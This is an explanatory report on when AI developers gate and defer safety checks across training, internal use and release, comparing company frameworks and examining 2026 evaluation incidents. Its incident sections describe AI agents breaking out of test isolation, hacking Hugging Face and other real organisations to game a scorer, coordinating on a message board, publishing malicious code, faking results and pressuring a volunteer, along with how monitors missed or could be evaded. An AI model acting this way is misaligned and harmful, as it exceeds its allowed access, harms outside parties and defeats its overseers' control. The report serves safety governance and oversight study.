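# Deferring Safety Sign-Off Between Stages of AI Development and Release

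## Stages, gates and the meaning of deferral

Companies that build advanced AI models decide several times during a model's development and release whether it is safe enough to continue. They may decide before or during training, before their own staff use the model, and before outsiders get access. Each of these points is a gate, which work may not pass until a named condition holds. A deferral lets work pass one gate but postpones a check due there until a later gate. Whether the delay is harmless or defeats the purpose of the check depends mostly on what the model can access in the meantime.

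### From plan to public

Suppose a developer plans to build a language model called Larch. At the planning stage, Larch is a budget, a list of data sources and a schedule, and it cannot affect anyone. This stage should still have a gate, because it is the only one at which the developer can avoid the risks of a trained model by not training it. The evaluation non-profit METR urged developers to forecast a model's capabilities and to avoid building one that their protections could not handle, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025).

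In pre-training, the developer runs a very large amount of text, images or audio through the model and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the duration at weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Larch has no users yet and normally no tools, but it now exists as a file that someone could steal. METR points out that this makes training harder to undo than release. A developer can end misuse through a public service by closing the service, whereas stopping a training run leaves the weights on disk. During the run, the developer also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one moment in its training (some developers call them snapshots). Any safety test during training runs on a checkpoint, so it measures a version of the model that a later one will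 soon replace.

Reinforcement learning comes next, as part of post-training. The developer sets Larch tasks, rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. When the tasks involve running code, Larch acts on real computers, within whatever restrictions the developer has put in place. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used. Larch may therefore be much more capable after this phase than before it.

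Evaluation takes place throughout the other stages, since developers typically alternate post-training with tests until the results satisfy them, and they usually also test intensively near the end. Testers often want a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide what the model can do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites a virology trial in which Anthropic used such a version of its Claude Mythos Preview model. Testing can also affect outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing safety testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

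Then the developer's own people start to use the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Unlike in development, the system is now performing real tasks. Larch can affect the company's staff and code and, if engineers give it access, the training of the next model. According to Delaney and colleagues, internal models and their users can often reach training infrastructure, the software that runs safety evaluations, security controls, and model weights. This stage can last weeks or months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, and an early version of Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement on 7 April.

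Internal deployment has no launch day, so it is hard to place a gate before it. Kwon and Casper note that staff can keep fine-tuning an internal system and connecting it to other systems without the version numbers and release dates that customers impose. If Larch's developer wants a gate here, it has to pick an observable event, such as creating the first account for an employee outside the test team.

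In a limited release, selected outside users get access under conditions. Larch can now affect organisations that the developer does not run, but the developer knows who they are. Access is usually hosted, which Partnership on AI's *Deployment Guidance* describes as use through a controlled interface, with limits and monitoring, in which users never possess the model itself. Mythos Preview went to a small set of cybersecurity partners this way in April 2026. General release opens the model to the public or to any paying customer, and the developer no longer knows who the users are. If it publishes the weights for download, it also cannot take the model back.

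The developer then updates Larch by fine-tuning it further and connecting it to new tools or databases. The version a customer uses in June may differ from the one that passed its tests in January, and an update can reopen a question that everyone thought was settled.

### What a gate consists of

A stage is a period of work, and a gate is a point where work stops unless a condition is met. Gates can apply at stages earlier than public release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces wording from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies that sign the code proceed with development, sale or use only if they have found the model's risks acceptable. Under that wording, continuing a training run can also depend on this finding.

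The condition at a gate usually combines a capability threshold with a safeguard. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger protection, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk, such as isolation from other networks, monitoring, access limits, or refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Thresholds can also determine which gate applies. In version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a "High" result requires safeguards against misuse before deployment, while a "Critical" result also requires safeguards during development.

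Passing the gate requires a sign-off, which is a decision by a named person or body, based on stated evidence, that the work may continue. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes justifying a deployment decision as documenting and validating the reasons for going ahead, given the results of the risk evaluation. A test score is only evidence for that decision. If Larch scores low on a biology test, the head of safety can sign off by writing down that this score, from this checkpoint, is good enough for this use.

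### Four things that can be late

When someone says that "the safety review" of a model came late, they could mean that the evidence, the safeguard, the decision or the published report was late. The harm differs a great deal depending on which it was.

Larch's biology results arrive two weeks after staff have begun to use it, and until then nobody knows whether it is dangerous in that respect. When evidence is late, the developer can make up for much of the delay by acting as if the worst plausible result had already come in. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar approach in 2025, when several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

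A late safeguard has no such remedy. If the system that monitors Larch's actions starts two weeks after staff begin using Larch, the model or a malicious employee could have copied the weights or tampered with code unobserved in that time. Reviewing any logs from those weeks may uncover the harm but cannot prevent it.

The decision can be late even when everything else is in order. The tests are complete and the monitor is running, but the team has carried on before anyone with authority looked at the results. The immediate danger may be low, but the gate did not operate, because nobody had a chance to refuse before the work continued. Someone asked to sign two weeks later would have to interrupt work already under way in order to refuse, which is harder than refusing before it starts.

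Finally, the developer may publish late. A system card is a developer's published report on one model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Suppose Larch's appears a month after release, but the tests, safeguards and sign-off were all in place beforehand. Users are no less protected during that month, but outsiders lose the chance to find a mistake in the developer's reasoning while it still matters. That loss is greater for internal models because, as Kwon and Casper observe, they produce none of the user reports or press coverage that tell outsiders about released models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* separates the duty to protect from the duty to report: the developer must keep safety measures in place throughout the model's life and submit a model report before release. A company could therefore breach one duty while meeting the other. An auditor who finds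 only "review postponed to launch" in the file should ask which of the four was missing: the tests, the safeguards, the sign-off or the published report.

### Deferral, waiver, repeat check, late rule

Other fields have used deferrals for longer, and their definitions carry over well. In American drug regulation, a company seeking approval for a medicine may have to study its effects in children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can defer those studies until a specified date after approval, for instance when the drug is ready for adults before the paediatric work is complete. The statute, available on govinfo, also requires the applicant to certify its grounds for the delay and submit a study plan. The studies are still required, but they now have a due date and a stated reason for the delay. The example is also useful because the missing evidence concerns children, while the drug is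 ready for use in adults.

A deferral for Larch could copy that arrangement. Suppose the developer's rules require a test of Larch's hacking ability before any staff use it, but the test environment is not ready. The head of safety lets twenty engineers use Larch on an isolated network, provided the test is done before any outside partner gets access. This is a conditional approval, meaning permission to proceed within set limits while a deferred check is outstanding. The interim exposure is the harm that the engineers or Larch could do between the two gates, and the limits are meant to keep it small.

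A waiver drops the check. For example, the head of safety might decide that Larch needs no hacking test because it is a smaller copy of a model that passed one. This can be reasonable, and the FDA also grants waivers, for example where studies would be impossible or highly impracticable. Justifying a waiver requires arguing that the check was never worth doing, whereas a deferral only requires arguing that the exposure until the check is done is tolerable. A deferral with no date and no later gate is hard to tell from a waiver, and people who would have refused a waiver may approve the deferral.

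The terms for these exceptions can mislead. In US Navy procurement, a "deferral" moves a test requirement to a later test period, which matches the usage here. A Navy "waiver", however, lets a programme enter operational trials without meeting one or more of twenty entry criteria, and does not change or delay any requirement. These definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense Inspector General's *Space and Naval Warfare Systems Command and Overall Navy Needs to Improve* (2015), an audit of how the Navy managed such requests. Of the nine programmes reviewed, four missed entry criteria without requesting waivers, and one did not request deferrals it needed. Six of the nine finished their initial trials with unresolved deficiencies that harmed their primary missions. The auditors traced the problem largely to unclear policy on when managers had to make these requests. The audit covered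 only nine programmes and had no comparison group, so it cannot show that proper requests would have prevented the deficiencies.

A repeat check happens early and again later. The developer runs the hacking test on a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning, and again on the finished Larch. Nobody has deferred anything, because the early test took place when it was due. The law firm Kennedys describes an arrangement of this kind under the EU code, with lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. But a token early run can let people describe a deferral as a repeat. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether any result of the early test could have stopped the work, because if none could, the later test is the real check.

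The remaining case is a rule that placed the check late from the start. Suppose the developer's policy had only ever required a hacking test before general release. Staff could use Larch for six weeks without one, and no one would have broken a rule or granted an exception. With no deferral to audit, the developer would pass a compliance check even if it might not pass a safety check. The exposure during those weeks could be the same as under a deferral, or worse, because nobody had a reason to set limits such as the isolated network. Late placement is also common. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which catalogues AI risks and documents about governing them, found that governance documents mention risks most often at the deployment, operation and monitoring stages. Kwon and Casper attribute the pattern in regulation to assumptions carried over from product law, where risk comes from use outside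 the company and duties begin when a product enters the market.

### Why not check everything early, or everything late

The case for waiting is that an early check examines an unfinished model. At a mid-training checkpoint, Larch lacks whatever post-training will add, as well as the tools and surrounding software that will make it more useful and more dangerous. A safeguard such as refusal training may not exist yet, in which case nobody can test it. Even a test of the finished model can underestimate its abilities. In its framework, as quoted by METR, OpenAI treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

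A late check, however, leaves the earlier stages uncovered. METR names three harms that a test before public release does little or nothing to prevent if the company has already been using the model internally: theft of the weights, misuse by employees, and a model that pursues unintended goals during training or internal work. At a minimum, METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It still considers the pre-release test probably necessary, but not sufficient on its own. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed around the 2024 summit in Seoul, are similar but less firm. They call for risk assessment before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training".

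Waiting also does not guarantee a more accurate evaluation. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, so a finished Larch may behave well in its final evaluation because it recognizes the test, and may not behave the same way with users.

Early results are also more informative about the finished model when a checkpoint crosses a threshold than when it falls short. If a half-trained Larch already crosses the hacking threshold, the finished one very probably will too, and the developer can start strengthening its safeguards months ahead. If the half-trained Larch falls short, that gives some reassurance about the checkpoint but much less about the model after reinforcement learning.

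## Finding the earliest stage at which each harm can occur

Deciding whether to defer a check starts with listing the harms it guards against and finding the first stage at which each could happen. If the work between the two gates cannot cause any of them, deferring the check has little downside. If the work can cause even one, deferral creates a risk of harm before the check is done, and someone has to justify that risk.

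A check often covers more harms than its name suggests. Larch's developer wanted to postpone a hacking test. The test's obvious purpose is to find out whether customers could use Larch for cybercrime, and there are no customers before release. But a model that can hack also creates risks before release. A disgruntled employee could use it to hack, thieves have more reason to steal it, and during training it is more likely to get past the restrictions on the computers it runs on. A developer that treats the test as a check on customer misuse and moves it to launch also postpones the check on these other harms, perhaps without noticing.

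Some checks do guard against a single harm that occurs late. Suppose another test measures how well Larch answers patients' questions about their medicines. Engineers may ask it the same questions during development, but hardly any of them will act on the answers. Nearly all the harm would come after release, so the test can wait until shortly before then.

When a harm first becomes possible depends more on who has access to the model and which systems it can use than on the official name of the stage. Nobody can steal the weights until they have been saved to a file, an employee cannot misuse the model without some way to send it prompts, and the model cannot act on other computers without tools. Developers often grant these kinds of access earlier than the stage names imply.

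| Harm | First stage at which it can happen | Latest defensible gate |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Pre-training, once the developer has saved a checkpoint worth stealing | Before the training run starts, for security around the weights |
| Misuse by an insider | Training or testing, once any employee can prompt a capable checkpoint | Before that first access, for access limits and logs; before wider staff use, for tests of dangerous capabilities |
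| Unauthorised actions by a model in training or testing | The first run in which the model has tools, usually during reinforcement learning | Before that run, for isolation and live monitoring, and again before each risky evaluation |
| Sabotage from internal use | Internal deployment, once the model can change code, training or security controls | Before the model gets that access |
| Misuse by the public | Limited release, or earlier if someone steals the weights | Before the first outside user gets access |

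In the last column, safeguards have earlier gates than test results because a developer can assume the worst when a result is late but cannot make up for a late safeguard.

The gate for theft comes earliest, and it is hard to meet because the developer has to secure the weights before it knows how valuable they will be. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company was already running reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview in February 2026. The weights had some protection, but Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. In early April, when the model had existed for more than a month, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to harden defences, partly because it thought the model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems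 that contain weights or customer data, and it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most of the teams involved had met their targets by early summer.

METR recommends, at minimum, testing for insider misuse before widespread internal use. This leaves a gap, because a helpful-only version of Larch might be open to a dozen testers before then, and any of them could misuse it. The test can't happen until the testers have access, so the developer has to rely on access limits and logs for that group.

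A model working as a coding assistant inside the company could commit sabotage, for example by inserting a flaw into the software that will train its successor. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic made a written case that the sabotage risk from internal and external use of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. Such a case is most useful before staff start giving the model real work, since sabotage could begin on the first day.

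### METR's argument about release tests

In January 2025, METR published its case against relying on tests before public release. METR argues that manufacturers can crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards shortly before sale because the main danger is to the consumer, but that a company can endanger the public just by possessing an AI model or using it internally. METR prefers to compare AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society requires strong security long before deployment.

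Whether a safety framework should centre on release depends mainly on where most of the risk comes from. METR accepts that this focus makes sense if most of the risk comes from malicious customers or mass adoption. It also credits release tests with preventing serious harms, such as outsiders using a company's service for cybercrime and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

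A release gate comes early enough to prevent only one of the five harms in the table, misuse by the public, and even then a thief could misuse a model that the company never releases. A bad result at release could prompt the developer to tighten security, but it could not recover a copy that had already been stolen. By release, insiders may have had the model for months, as OpenAI's staff did with GPT-4. A release test might reveal a tendency towards sabotage, but only after the model had worked on the company's code and perhaps on the software that runs the test. Harms that depend on large numbers of users, including abuse of the public service and the effects of mass adoption, do not occur until release.

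A developer could run "pre-deployment" tests before its staff use the model, and so cover internal misuse. METR's wording allows for this, since METR criticizes such tests for missing internal misuse only if they come after internal use begins. But testing earlier would still not protect the weights or cover what a model does during training.

The argument also had little direct evidence in January 2025. METR's post gave no example of an unreleased model that had harmed anyone outside the company developing it. By the end of summer 2026, there were several such examples.

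### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on an internal research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it has since released. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped their isolated environment and got into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

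The models were trying to get a good score. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, examined records of the incident at OpenAI's request. They concluded that the agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) already knew how to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

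OpenAI's technical report and its shorter public account give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign or event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Work continues; leaders of the July response do not grasp the significance of the messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious network activity, which responders trace to a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
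| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service, and responders find that agents had compromised it | Staff take the service offline, rebuild it and fix the weaknesses they know of |
| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI does not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI does not detect it |
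| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI investigates and begins stopping the evaluation runs |
| 20 July | Investigators connect OpenAI's agents to the intrusion | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

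OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of this, so a gate before public release would never have applied to it, however strict. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the model, for internal research. On 19 July a second internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release also gained administrator access to the company's systems.

GPT-5.6 Sol was due to be released, and its agents took part in the intrusion on a smaller scale. But a test of the product as sold might have been reassuring, because OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. Testing can therefore be more dangerous than public release for unauthorised actions of this kind, because testers deliberately remove protections that the public version has.

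The first signs appeared before the evaluations. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. The next day, another agent in the same training experiment used a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials to look for it. Because this happened about eight weeks before the main intrusion, the table lists the first run with tools as the earliest stage at which this harm can occur.

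The decisions of 27 June and 7 July were sign-offs in practice. On 27 June the on-call staff let a run continue after tracing suspicious activity to it. Responders repaired the weaknesses they knew about before the restart on 7 July, but the same models went back to the same kind of task. Nobody had established whether the models would look for another way out, and they found one within about a day. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not yet understand what the earlier events implied about containment and the models' behaviour. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the public summary, published the same day, says "should have".

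Most of what is known about those decisions comes from OpenAI itself. Forlini reports that the company asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the late-May observation or the advice of 27 June. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors knowing about this incident, so they may do less well against a different one.

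### Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs, and four of those runs affected the same organisation. In each incident, Claude was supposed to break into a fictional target as an exercise but entered a real organisation's systems.

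In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in the hour or so it was online. The third model was an internal research prototype with no planned general release, so no release gate would have covered this case either. It broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped only by chance.

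The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found none of them until 24 July, the day after its review began. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed them either. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic had missed it in July because its search left out a set of transcripts. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

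The delay matters for sign-offs as well as for the victims, because a developer can run a test on schedule and still decide on release without knowing the results. All of these tests were of a type that Anthropic regularly runs before release. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 around 30 June. That was more than three weeks before Anthropic learned of the malicious package. If the test ran before the decision to restore access, as pre-release tests normally do, the most worrying evidence about the model was in a log that nobody had read when that decision was made.

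The checks aimed at the models' behaviour did not help either. Anthropic says its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misconduct this severe. Requiring sign-off earlier would not have fixed that unless the audit had also included a different kind of test. Anthropic has since added one that imitates the July cases.

### Comparing the causes

OpenAI's models defeated an isolated environment that staff had set up. Anthropic's test machines were connected to the internet from the start because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, although Claude had been told in its instructions that they were not. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) to note that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape".

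In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It had changed its mind by September, after researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly continued anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The company still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. Both explanations can be true, and a reviewer would need to address both before letting such tests restart.

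A British incident had a different cause, an outdated approval. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given the models internet access so that the test would resemble a real attack. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in late July, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, and the volunteer refused. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

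In all three cases, the testers had removed safeguards on purpose and had no live monitoring that could stop the runs. Many of the tasks also had no legitimate solution, or appeared to have none. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the task as the only way to succeed.

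This evidence supports METR's claim about timing better than it supports METR's specific concerns. METR worried about models that pursue their own goals, sabotage research or copy their own weights out of the company, but the models in these incidents were trying to complete the tasks their testers had set. None of the three cases involved stolen weights or a malicious employee either, so the table's early gates for those harms are still based on reasoning about access.

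It is also hard to say how common such incidents are. Anthropic's July figures work out at about one run in 23,500, and AISI's at about one in 12. A gap is to be expected, because AISI allowed internet access in every run and used Mythos 5 in a large share of its runs. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the British case from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. However, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

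Milder cases occurred outside cybersecurity tests. In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions in evaluations and in internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). One model ran commands on a university's server after a scientific tool there returned an error, and in another run a model sent police a tip containing invented information (The Tribune, *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*). Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal, but these cases mean that developers need precautions beyond their cybersecurity tests.

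### Checking the evaluation before running it

OpenAI runs evaluations like the one in July to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, and Anthropic gives the same reason for its own. The evaluation that caused the harm was therefore part of the release check, and it needed its own check beforehand. This complicates METR's advice to test earlier, because running a dangerous-capability test earlier means that a model of unknown ability, with its safeguards off, starts attempting attacks earlier too.

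The earlier check can concentrate on the test environment, since nobody can know how capable a model is before testing it. An engineer can check whether a machine has an open connection to the internet without running the model, and that check would have exposed the fault behind Anthropic's incidents. A configuration check would not have been enough at OpenAI, because the models used weaknesses that nobody knew about. OpenAI also needed a deliberate attempt to break the isolation, and a monitor that could stop the run if the isolation failed anyway.

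Anthropic now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. Before the main runs, they should also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally with a second isolated environment around the first. They should confirm that the task has a solution and tell the model what it must not touch. Anthropic recommends phrasing these limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because its earlier prompts had described the environment and the description was false.

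The monitor needs testing too. Anthropic tested several of its newer monitors on the July transcripts. The ones that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably, but one type that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it relied on the model's written reasoning that the systems were simulated. Before a risky evaluation, a team could run its monitor on known bad transcripts, including some in which the model gives a plausible excuse.

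Both companies protected their evaluations less well than some of their other work. OpenAI says it was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents, but those monitors did not run on the July tests. Anthropic says its hardening effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". One possible reason is that people think of evaluations as safeguards, so they do not list them among the activities that need safeguards.

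For Larch, this means the developer can postpone the hacking test to the end of reinforcement learning only if the isolation and monitoring are ready when that training starts, because the model will have tools throughout. The test will then need its own sign-off, which should name the person who can stop a run and state what happens if the evidence is unclear. OpenAI also paused some of its training after the incident, and has since reversed the default that its on-call staff applied on 27 June. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

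## What AI companies' own frameworks require at each stage

A safety framework sets out what a developer commits to do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Anyone asked to approve a deferral should read it first, because it shows whether postponing a check would break a public commitment or only change an internal plan. The large developers' frameworks require few checks at fixed points, and most of those come just before external release.

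### Reading a framework for its gates

To understand what a commitment requires, a reader needs to know what triggers it, which gate it applies to, who decides, and whether the developer must act before work continues or may act afterwards. Suppose the framework for Larch contained this sentence: "If a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, the head of safety will confirm before external deployment that its safeguards are adequate." The trigger is an ability, the gate is external deployment, and the head of safety must decide beforehand. The commitment doesn't cover internal use, so staff could use Larch for a year without safeguards and the developer would not have broken it.

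When a framework requires safety testing can depend on how it defines "deployment". Some companies count use by their own staff, others count only use by outsiders, and a single framework may do both in different places. Comparative surveys can hide these differences. METR lists halting conditions and evaluation timetables among the common elements of company policies, while noting that each policy is distinct. Two companies can share an element on that list even if one tests a model before staff use it and the other tests only before launch.

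OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, says risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". The word "may" makes this optional, so an auditor could not find a breach even if the company never tested during development. The framework is much firmer about the period just before deployment, when covered models undergo a set of automated evaluations.

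It also matters whether a framework specifies what happens if a condition isn't met in time. Without a rule for exceptions, whoever has final authority can grant them on any terms.

### OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In general, a model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. This rule applies even to models that OpenAI never plans to release, but the specific duties differ between the three abilities.

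| Ability and level | During development | Before internal use | Before external release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Security controls | No specific duty | Safeguards against misuse |
| Cybersecurity, High | Security controls | Safeguards against a misaligned model, if the use is large-scale | Safeguards against misuse |
| AI self-improvement, High | Security controls | No specific duty | No specific duty |
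| Any of the three, Critical | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls | Same halt | Same halt |

A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI requires the internal gate in the cybersecurity row because a model that can bypass isolation and monitoring could leave the company unable to track any other risk.

A model reaches High in the self-improvement category if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer would. This row is harder to understand because that help occurs inside the company, yet the only specific duty is to secure the model. Under a separate heading for less mature risks, OpenAI also lists requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in any category. But it calls this a "potential response", so an auditor could not treat a missing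 report as a clear breach.

The framework also does not define "large-scale". Presumably, two thousand engineers using Larch for daily work would count as large-scale, and twenty using it on an isolated network would not. A developer that copies this wording should set a numerical threshold, or a growing pilot could become large-scale without anyone noticing.

OpenAI has considerable discretion over which models the framework covers. The framework applies to every frontier model planned for external deployment, and to agents used only internally if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. During development, if OpenAI's own forecasts suggest a severe risk, it picks a checkpoint to assess. The unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion would therefore have needed review only if OpenAI had judged that it met one of these conditions.

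The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so an auditor of a deferral should expect to find a recommendation as well as an approval. If the recommendation is missing, the leadership may have acted within its powers, but nobody independent of the decision has recorded a view on the risk.

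One clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. An approver should not accept "our competitor has already shipped" as a reason for deferral unless someone has shown that all these conditions hold.

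OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A commentary from the same month, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use but objected that the safeguard sections set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair as far as the framework's text goes. OpenAI fixes when safeguards must be assessed and lists types of evidence, such as expert attempts to defeat them, but it leaves the passing score to be chosen for each deployment.

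#### Is version 2 still in force?

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it appears not to have done so in time. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it said it could not rule out Critical ability in its Astra model, and it paused the Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI wrote the stricter controls after the model existed, while work was waiting on them, though it could argue that they were the specification the framework required before development continued.

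Between those two announcements, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. OpenAI was still working on a framework for its training practices when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. It argued there that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. No revised Preparedness Framework appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page, so version 2 was apparently still in force.

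OpenAI's practice nevertheless goes further than that text. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. That would put a general gate before internal use, whereas version 2 has one only for models with High cybersecurity ability and for Critical models. But a company can change a practice described in a post more easily than a commitment in a framework that has its own amendment procedure. Someone auditing a deferral at OpenAI would therefore need to record which document each requirement came from.

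#### The framework for legal duties

OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, dated May 2026, though OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the Frontier Governance Framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

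The lower bar applies only partly to internal use. The newer framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise from circumventing oversight. If an employee caused an accident with an unreleased model that killed 200 people, the harm would be too small for the Preparedness Framework. The newer framework would probably not cover it either, because the model had not evaded oversight.

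For harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, OpenAI thinks that monitoring after deployment may work better than evaluation before it, so it has deliberately placed this check late. There is some logic to this, because influence campaigns depend on many people using or encountering a model, which laboratory tests capture poorly. But it also means that OpenAI can release a model without having measured this risk and without needing a deferral.

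### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The framework sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. They cover help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. The company runs early-warning evaluations designed to alert its teams before a model reaches one of these levels, so they have time to prepare a response.

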